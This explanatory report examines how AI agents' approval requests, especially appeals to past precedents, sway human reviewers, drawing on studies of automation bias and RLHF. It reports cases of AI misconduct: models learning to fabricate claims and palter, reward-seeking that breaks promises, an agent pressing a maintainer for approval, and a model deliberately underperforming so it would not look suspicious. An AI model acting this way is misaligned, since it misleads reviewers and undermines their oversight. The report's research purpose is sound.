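# How AI agents' appeals to past cases affect human approval of their actions

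## Approval requests and how to tell whether a reviewer was misled

An approval request is a message in which an AI agent proposes an action and waits for a person, the reviewer, to allow or refuse it. Here, an agent is a program that uses a language model to do multi-step work through other software, such as sending email, running commands, changing records or spending money. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, classifies runtime approval as the only safeguard that pauses the agent and hands the decision to a human. The simplest requests have two buttons, allow and deny. Some products also let the reviewer edit the action first or send back comments.

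Programmers already get approval requests from AI agents at work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026. The paper's own survey of 203 developers suggests that clicking "allow" is weak evidence that someone reviewed the action carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

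An agent may also give a reason with its request, such as that someone approved a similar action before or that the same step worked last time. To tell whether such reasons lead reviewers to approve actions they would otherwise reject, we need to be clear about what the reviewer receives and what would count as being misled by it.

### The discount request

Suppose an AI sales agent handles contract renewals for a company that caps renewal discounts at 10% unless someone approves an exception for service failures. The agent asks a finance reviewer to allow 20% for one customer. It cites three serious outages in the last quarter and a support ticket marked "cancel unless fixed", and adds that a vice president once approved a similar discount after a similar run of outages.

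The example comes from *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity: Context graphs*, a December 2025 essay by Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg, published by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital. The details here follow Phoenix's retelling in *Context Graphs Turn Decisions Into Data*. The essay is an investor's argument for a market, not a study of reviewers.

The finance reviewer gets four things in one message. The first is the proposed action, which is to set this customer's discount to 20%. A form with the customer's name, the figure and two buttons would be enough to convey this part.

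Even the bare form implies a recommendation, because the agent picked 20% and not 10% or 15%. In *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, McKenzie and colleagues (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and found that people assume whoever sets a default recommends it. A proposed discount is not a default, since nothing happens until the reviewer presses a button, but reviewers probably draw a similar conclusion from it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough attention to contrary evidence, can therefore operate before the agent has given any reason.

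In its explanation, the agent cites the outages and the angry ticket. These are claims about the case at hand, and the reviewer can check them against the incident log, but they may not be why the agent proposed the discount. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents can give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. The sales agent might have chosen 20% because bigger discounts close more renewals, and found the outages to support it afterwards. The outages would still be real and relevant to the decision, but the reviewer would be wrong to read the rationale (the reason an agent gives for a proposed action) as an account of how the agent arrived at the proposal.

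The last item is the precedent, the vice president's earlier approval in a different case. The agent can cite it only because the company keeps a searchable record of past decisions. Unlike the outage reports, a precedent shows that a senior person with authority has already approved something similar. The reviewer has to judge how similar the two cases are, usually with much less information about the old case than about the new one.

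Separating the parts of the message lets an experimenter test which one affects approval. Suppose one group of reviewers sees the bare form, a second group sees the form with the outages, and a third group sees the form with the outages and the vice president. If approvals jump only in the third group, the precedent caused the increase. A study that compares only the bare form with the full message can find an effect but can't show which part caused it.

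### When persuasion is a failure

A reviewer can be right to change her mind after reading a rationale. The discount policy allows for service failures, so if the finance reviewer would have refused an unexplained 20% discount but approves it after reading about three real outages, the rationale has given her information that should affect her decision.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how the information shown to reviewers affects their approvals. The researchers built approval requests that look harmless on their own. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history reveals the violation. Eighty volunteers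 each judged twelve requests, half of them violations, through one of four interfaces. Reviewers approved 55.0% of the violating requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 24.2% when they saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a short statement of the combined effect.

Most of that drop came from adding facts. The last step, organising a plain chronological log without changing its facts, had an adjusted effect of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. The facts came from a monitor that recorded the agent's actions rather than from the agent's own account, so the study is evidence for the value of good information, not of agents' arguments.

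In its 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute said that an agent under test had pressed an outside software maintainer to approve a change, which a human reviewer refused.

The failure that matters is wrongful approval, which means approving an action that the reviewer would have rejected if fully informed. An approval that departs from written policy is not necessarily wrongful, since a 20% discount can be a proper exception. Whether the customer later renews or leaves also does not change whether the approval was wrongful. If the reviewer approved the discount only because the agent attributed another customer's outages to this account, the approval was wrongful even if the customer renews.

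Nobody can observe what a fully informed reviewer would have done, so experimenters use stand-ins. Hossain and colleagues counted an approval as unsafe when the action broke the user's stated restriction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counted actions that went beyond the assigned task. The choice of stand-in matters. Among Yan's participants who decided on each action individually, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone an airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. The call counts as overreach, but many of those people would presumably stand by their decision. Only 7 of the 34 let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, raise the same difficulty about unfair outputs, since someone has to choose a standard of fairness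 before anyone can measure how well people detect unfairness.

Reviewers miss things for many reasons, so a wrongful approval does not by itself show that a rationale misled anyone. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and deliberately made no recommendation, yet the same 34 people still approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. A rationale misled a reviewer if she approved an action that she would have rejected without the rationale and would also have rejected had she known all the facts. One person cannot decide the same request afresh both with and without the rationale, so the evidence has to come from comparing approval rates across many similar requests, some with rationales and some without, where the correct decision for each is known.

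### Sensitivity and the rejection threshold

Comparing rates of wrongful approval is not enough on its own, because a reviewer can avoid every wrongful approval by refusing everything. The usual remedy is signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from background noise. Langer and colleagues proposed it as a framework for human oversight, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

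In the model, every request arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests arouse more on average, but some harmless requests look more suspicious than some harmful ones. The reviewer refuses a request when her suspicion exceeds a certain level, called the rejection threshold. The model describes her by this threshold and by her sensitivity, which is how far apart harmful and harmless requests look to her.

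Both come from two shares that an experimenter can count. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects, and F the share of harmless requests that she rejects. Then:

- sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d' of zero means the reviewer rejects harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, which is no better than guessing. A c of zero puts the threshold midway between the two kinds of request, and a higher c means she needs more suspicion before she refuses. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, as do the simple models summarised in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a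 paper on perception. The paper also notes that people can adjust the threshold to suit the payoffs. A reviewer who would lose her job over one bad approval will probably refuse more requests, without being any better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones.

In two hypothetical scenarios, an agent sends the same 1,000 requests to the same reviewer, and 50 of them are harmful. The requests include rationales only in the second scenario.

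| Invented example | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected (of 50) | 30 | 15 |
| Harmless requests rejected (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Wrongful approvals | 20 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Threshold, c | 0.51 | 1.29 |

Accuracy rises by six points even though wrongful approvals rise by three quarters, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones nineteen to one. The reviewer correctly approves 76 more harmless requests and wrongly approves 15 more harmful ones. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 without reading them would score 95.0%, better than either column. If 500 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and H and F stayed the same, accuracy would instead fall from 75% to 64%.

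Sensitivity (d') is essentially unchanged, with the two values differing by less than 0.01 before rounding. The reviewer tells harmful requests from harmless ones just as well with the rationales as without them, but she needs more suspicion before she refuses a request. If the rationales had helped her make that distinction, d' would have gone up.

The starting rates are plausible. The invented reviewer begins by approving 40% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action allowed 40.3% of overreaching actions and 94.1% of required ones.

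Better information produces a different pattern from the invented reviewer's. Applying the formulas to the pooled counts of Hossain and colleagues gives a d' of about 1.26 for the short description and about 1.77 for the fullest interface, while c falls from about 0.75 to about 0.19. Reviewers with the fullest interface told the two kinds of request apart better. They were also more willing to refuse, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8%, against 91.7% with the short description). These figures are rough because they pool twenty people per interface, but the difference from the invented reviewer is clear enough.

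Bad advice can also reduce sensitivity (d'). *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports an experiment in which people searched for cancers, sometimes with computer-generated marks. Their d' was highest when the marks were correct, lower with no marks, and lowest when the marks were wrong. An agent might similarly reduce a reviewer's sensitivity if it produced its most convincing precedents for its worst requests.

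People's decision thresholds can shift without a change in their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before answering that the theme was there. People who could explore the evidence with no recommendation kept about the same threshold as people with no AI help. Because the task was a word puzzle and not an approval request, the study shows that advice can move a threshold, but not how far it would move a reviewer's threshold for approving an action.

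The threshold can also move toward rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as automated reviewers that could always see evidence of every error. As the accompanying account of the work grew from nothing to a detailed story of careful checking, the share of correct recommendations the models rejected rose from 39% to 60%. They caught nearly every error throughout. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because c moved; d' did not fall. No human reviewed the same items, so the result is little more than a warning against assuming that reasons always make a reviewer more lenient.

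### What a shift costs, and how to see one

Whether the hypothetical reviewer's shift is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chen and colleagues weight each mistake by its harm and add up the results. The rationales lead to 15 more wrongful approvals and 76 fewer needless refusals, so they do more harm than good if a wrongful approval is more than about five times as harmful as a needless refusal (76 divided by 15). Wrongly deleting a customer database would easily exceed that ratio, but an unwarranted 20% discount on a small account might not.

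A company that looked only at its approval log would see little of this. In the invented example, the approval rate rises from 87.5% to 96.6%, which a manager could reasonably take as a sign that the agent has improved. The log does not record which approvals were wrongful or how much thought went into them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that when people lack adequate visibility and control, an approval prompt can give the appearance of supervision without the conditions they need to act on it.

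A working organisation can estimate H by planting harmful requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests in which reviewers receive materially incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. If reviewers approve these, their approvals are a formality, and the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is under the company's policy. Estimating F requires a matching set of requests that someone has already checked and found sound.

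A real study would need a fairly large number of harmful requests. With only 50, as in the invented counts, the margin of error on each d' of 1.53 would be roughly 0.4 either way, even if every decision were independent, so the study could not rule out a moderate change in sensitivity. Adding harmless requests would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the harmful ones. To test the effect of citing precedents, the company would plant each wrong proposal in two versions, one citing an earlier approval and one not, and send them to different reviewers.

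## How agents find past cases and learn which reasons win approval

An agent that cites an earlier approval has usually looked it up in a store of past decisions. Whether and how it then presents the case depends on the developer's instructions and on how the developer trained the underlying language model. The search can return the wrong case, and training can teach the model to offer whatever reasons win approval.

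### From stored decision to cited precedent

A decision record is a stored account of a past decision, its reasons and its approver, which an agent can search. Vendors call it a decision trace. John Stegeman, in *What are decision traces in a context graph?*, explains how the database company Neo4j handles these records, using a customer's refund as the example. With the search step filled in from Neo4j's *Reasoning Memory* documentation, the process runs as follows:

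1. The agent starts work on a refund, and the software opens a record with a short description of the task.
2. The software adds each step as it happens, including the agent's stated thought, the tools it used and what they returned. In the example, a policy lookup returns that the order is eligible within a 30-day window.
3. The software closes the record with an outcome, "Refund approved", and a flag that marks the task as a success.
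4. When another refund request arrives, the software turns its description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
5. The software compares this embedding with the stored ones and returns the closest records. Stegeman's sample code asks for three.
6. The language model reads those records before it acts, and can cite one of them to a reviewer.

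*Context Graphs*, a product page from Leena AI, which sells agents for office work, includes a sample of the resulting message. A new data analyst needs access to company data before finishing security training, which policy forbids. The agent asks for a decision and a rule it can apply next time. The approver allows access if a manager at vice-president level or above agrees, the data is read-only and not sensitive, and the access expires after 72 hours. Two weeks later, another new hire is in the same position. The agent lists those conditions as precedent and ends its message with "Proceeding unless you want to override."

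This is no longer strictly an approval request, because the agent does not wait for an answer. A reviewer who doesn't respond has in effect agreed. The agent goes back to a human if the new case breaks one of the listed conditions, so this check depends heavily on whether the list includes the conditions that mattered.

### Where the search goes wrong

Two requests can read almost the same but differ in the fact that decides them. "20% renewal discount after three outages" describes both a customer whose supplier failed and a customer who broke its own network, but only the first has a claim under a policy that makes exceptions for service failures. Neo4j's demonstration for a bank, *Hands On With Context Graphs And Neo4j*, is meant to reduce this problem by adding to the text search a comparison of how decisions connect to accounts, people and policies. However, the sample code printed with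 it runs the text search twice and never runs the other comparison. The code also sets no minimum similarity score, so it would return the five nearest cases even if none were comparable.

Written conditions can also omit the reason for an approval. In Leena AI's example, the manager wanted early access because a customer was waiting for a piece of work. The stored rule leaves this out, so the next new hire can get the same access with no deadline. The approver may have intended that, but nobody could tell from the record.

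Another weakness is that a record may contain an approval but no result. Stegeman's sample code marks the refund as a success when it is approved, before anyone could know whether the customer had a valid claim. The comment above the search describes it as retrieving "what worked before", but with records like these it retrieves what someone approved.

An agent's search can also leave out refusals. Neo4j's documentation describes a search that returns both failures and successes, but the sample code in Neo4j's *Meet Lenny's Memory* uses a setting that returns only successes. If a company files refused requests as failures, an agent with that setting would find the one manager who approved a large discount and miss the four who refused. Developers can choose to include refusals. In the bank demonstration, a customer asks for a $25,000 increase in her credit limit. The agent finds three earlier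 rejections on her record, one of them for suspected fraud, and recommends refusing the request or sending it to a senior reviewer.

Finally, the language model can misdescribe the records it receives or invent new ones. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, gave small models a fixed list of evidence from historical London trials and had them argue for conviction. Even before training in persuasion, the models made up about one claim per three-round game against a sceptical juror. Stronger models may well do better, but the experiment shows that a model given the right documents won't necessarily stick to them.

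It is unclear how often any of this happens in a working company. The vendors explain what their products are supposed to do but give no error rates.

### How one approval becomes grounds for the next

Every approval goes back into the store, which vendors present as an advantage. In another of Leena AI's examples, a financial controller approves a $450 electricity bill that lacks a purchase order number. The agent asks whether this is a one-time exception, and the controller replies that utility bills under $1,000 never need a purchase order number. The next month, a $200 internet bill goes through without anyone seeing it. The decision about one $450 bill now covers all utility bills under $1,000, though the controller chose that limit and the agent cannot raise it alone.

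A limit can move more easily when the agent cites earlier cases instead of a written rule. Suppose reviewers at the company with the 10% cap on renewal discounts will accept up to two percentage points more than the precedent cited. The agent always cites the most generous approval so far and asks for the most it can get.

| Request | Precedent cited | Discount approved | Points above precedent | Points above the 10% cap |
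|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, only the cap | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12% | 14% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 14% | 16% | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 16% | 18% | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 18% | 20% | 2 | 10 |

After n approvals, the working limit is 10 + 2n percent, so five approvals raise it from 10% to 20%. Each reviewer agreed to an increase of at most two points, and all of them would have refused 20% if they had compared it with the cap. By the fifth request, the agent can truthfully cite four approvals, but only the first reviewer weighed the discount against the policy.

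Citing the average would slow this drift but not stop it. If the agent cited the mean of the cap and all the discounts approved so far, the fifth discount would be about 14.6%. These figures are invented to show that the limit can drift even when the records are honest and each reviewer is fairly cautious. They are not evidence of how often real limits drift.

### Training that rewards looking right

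When an agent searches past cases for "what worked", the search favours approaches that people approved. Neo4j describes this as learning from experience without retraining. Training can also build the same preference into the model.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the second. The developer wants correct answers, but the score measures likely approval. If people tend to approve confident, well-supported answers, the model can raise its score by sounding confident and well supported, whether or not it is right.

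Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mathematically for one trait, agreeing with the user. They show that the direction of the change depends on whether the trait and the learned reward go together in the model's answers before training. The same algebra works for any trait, including citing a precedent. Let p be the share of answers that have the trait, Δ the average extra reward those answers receive, and β the strength of training. For a small β, in the usual model of this training:

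change in p ≈ β · p(1 − p) · Δ

If the extra reward, Δ, is the same for every answer with the trait, training with strength β multiplies the odds of the trait by e^(βΔ). For example, if a model cites a precedent in 20% of its rationales before training and βΔ is 2, it would cite one in about 65% afterward. The quality of the precedents affects this result only if it affects the reward.

The best-known experiment with human judges, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Evaluators earned more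 for correct judgements.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built for this task and the other with a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

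| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column is 1 − H in the earlier notation. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's fabricated quotations and statistics were more convincing than the untrained model's, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

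### Objections and later tests

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to under 500. They estimate that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. As a result, the trained model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not assess whether its answers were correct.

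In the LessWrong post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll then reran the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model and full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but truncated the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that truncation is common in training software and that a reward model without the passage represents people who have no time to check long documents.

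The objection counts strongly against the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default. The human results still support the narrower claim that training can make a model more persuasive but no more correct when the model cannot find the right answer and the grader cannot check it. A reviewer who cannot open the old case is in much the same position as that grader. However, the agent usually has more information than Wen's model did, so it could often win approval by being right.

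In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models as shopping assistants that could see whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, or that this information was missing. After training for user satisfaction, one model claimed the product had the feature in 67.9% of cases where it did not, up from 11.8% before training. When the information was missing, it made the claim in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%. The models were small and are now old, but they could have answered honestly, unlike those in Wen's reading task.

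Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. It became much more common after training, and the associated loss to the shopper nearly doubled. Paltering is probably the closest match to a bad appeal to precedent. A reviewer who checks the statement "A vice president approved a similar discount" may find that it is true, but it still misleads her if the agent leaves out that the earlier customer had a contract promising compensation.

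Wei and colleagues then trained their courtroom models with a reward only for changing the juror's mind, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six against the sceptical juror, and rose less with a neutral juror. This counts against the idea that tougher reviewers will produce more honest agents. The juror was another language model, so the study measures what the persuader learned, not how people would have reacted.

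Penalising misleading tactics more than halved their use in both models, but made the models considerably less persuasive. Training taught the models to recognise fabricated claims almost perfectly, but barely changed how often they used misleading tactics.

Models can also learn to work out what their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. They trained one copy to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other to believe the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a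 promise to a supervisor.

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. None of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released. If a company trains a permission-seeking agent on its reviewers' decisions, the reviewers become part of the grader. The result suggests that such an agent could learn to follow what reviewers reward even where the company wants something else.

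### Many claims, fewer of them true

This matters more because accurate reasons are not always the most persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in Britain and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence was the most effective instruction, 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

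The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it became no more convincing. More likely, the models ran short of good facts and kept making claims anyway.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

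A single approval request would probably have a smaller effect than these conversations, because it is shorter and a finance reviewer has more reason to check a claim than a survey participant does. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a single written message. An agent that adds a fourth and fifth precedent may still gain approvals simply because it cites more cases.

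### When the stated reason is not the real one

All of this assumes that an agent's rationale reflects how it reached its proposal, which it may not. Even the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer may not reveal the real reason. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour partly because such reasoning often does not clearly match the final action. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, their two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader.

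A model's reasoning can also be accurate and have little effect on what it writes. Some of Wei's models correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them in their arguments. When Liang and colleagues told models to reason before answering, the models produced more paltering and empty rhetoric, so asking an agent to reason first will not necessarily make its rationale more honest.

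As with the outages, the finance reviewer can check the old case, but she has no comparable way to check whether it had anything to do with the proposal.

### Mistake, habit or deception

Suppose the agent tells the finance reviewer that a vice president approved a similar discount, but the old case involved a billing error and no outages. This could be an honest mistake if the search returned a poor match and the model misread it. It could also be a learned habit, where the model mentions past approvals because doing so has tended to earn reward, and whether they fit the current case has little effect. Or it could be intentional deception, where the agent recognizes that the cases differ and hides the difference because the reviewer would otherwise refuse.

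Agents surely make honest mistakes, given how the searches work, and training can cause them too. Wei and colleagues gave their models fabricated claims and asked whether each was true. Models with more persuasion training accepted more of the false claims, and they did even worse when asked mid-argument, while playing the prosecutor. Some of the fabrication therefore happened because the models didn't notice that the claims were false.

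The evidence best supports the learned habit as an explanation. When the researchers used multiple-choice questions to estimate the beliefs of Liang's shopping assistant separately from its claims, they found that it had lost track of the facts far less than its claims suggested. It mostly seemed to have stopped reporting them. Wei's models kept using misleading tactics after they had learned to spot fabrications. A reward for being believed is enough to explain both results, without any plan to deceive.

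There are examples of intentional deception. Some of the o3 versions broke their promise after reasoning explicitly about the conflict. Højmark and colleagues also recount a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Models can also mislead when told to. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered quiz takers to wrong answers more effectively than people paid to do so. But that result doesn't show that models are inclined to deceive without instruction, and the o3 versions had no safety training.

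No agent in these experiments cited a past approval to a human reviewer. The idea that agents learn to cite weak precedents is an inference from how models argue in shops, courtrooms and quizzes. It applies most to agents whose training rewards approval or whose memory records approval as success.

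## Deference to recommendations and the effect of repeated approvals

A reviewer can approve a bad request without reading any reason for it, perhaps because she assumes the agent is usually right or because she has stopped reading requests. Either habit produces wrongful approvals even when the agent cites no precedent.

### Missed problems and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment on automation bias, a flight simulation study that she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that displayed an alert for these events and showed which button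 to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and an error of commission when a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

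The students afterwards guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Overestimating the aid's accuracy therefore does not explain why they followed it when accurate gauges were on the same screen. They may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and given them less weight, but the experiment does not show which.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, if all mistakes are equally harmful, an aid would have to fail on roughly one event in five before people did better without it.

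If the finance reviewer approves a 20% discount although the incident log shows no outages, she makes an error of commission. If the agent also changes the customer's payment terms without mentioning it, and she doesn't notice, she makes an error of omission. An appeal to precedent mainly increases the risk of errors of commission.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Programmers who use agents are usually in that position, because an agent's request for approval interrupts work they are trying to finish.

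### Doctors given faulty advice

More recent experiments have tested professionals on tasks from their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

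Physicians who got flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for physicians who got error-free recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the first group's first-choice accuracy on the three cases with flawed advice was only about 62%.

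Some of that gap reflects the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of bad advice, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. However, some physicians never looked at the recommendations, which probably made the gap smaller. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a short notice of the trial in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

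Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among radiologists, in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

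An agent whose first requests are all harmless builds credibility in much the same way. But every radiologist saw the ten good early suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed.

### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people who, unlike those described above, were deciding whether to let an agent act. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and worked in an environment built for the experiment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.

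Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run whichever button the tester pressed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier that replaces the human reviewer in Anthropic's "auto mode" blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

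| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

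In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

### How much the 13.6% can show

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Someone who might stop a destructive command on her own laptop may reasonably let it run in a disposable environment. Knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made the testers more careful, but probably not enough to offset the low stakes. The rate for work that people care about could be well above 13.6%.

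Anthropic has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose which mode to work in. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest jobs, those sessions would contain more harm even if review were equally good in both modes.

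Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It published the study on August 7, and a week later auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of its plans. That is a reason to scrutinize what the study left out, especially how often the testers and the automated reviewer refused harmless commands. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether the fall from 17% to 5% reflects lower sensitivity or a higher rejection threshold. The 910 approvals of a clearly dangerous command are harder to dismiss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

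The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence of careless review, because careful review could also produce a high rate. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

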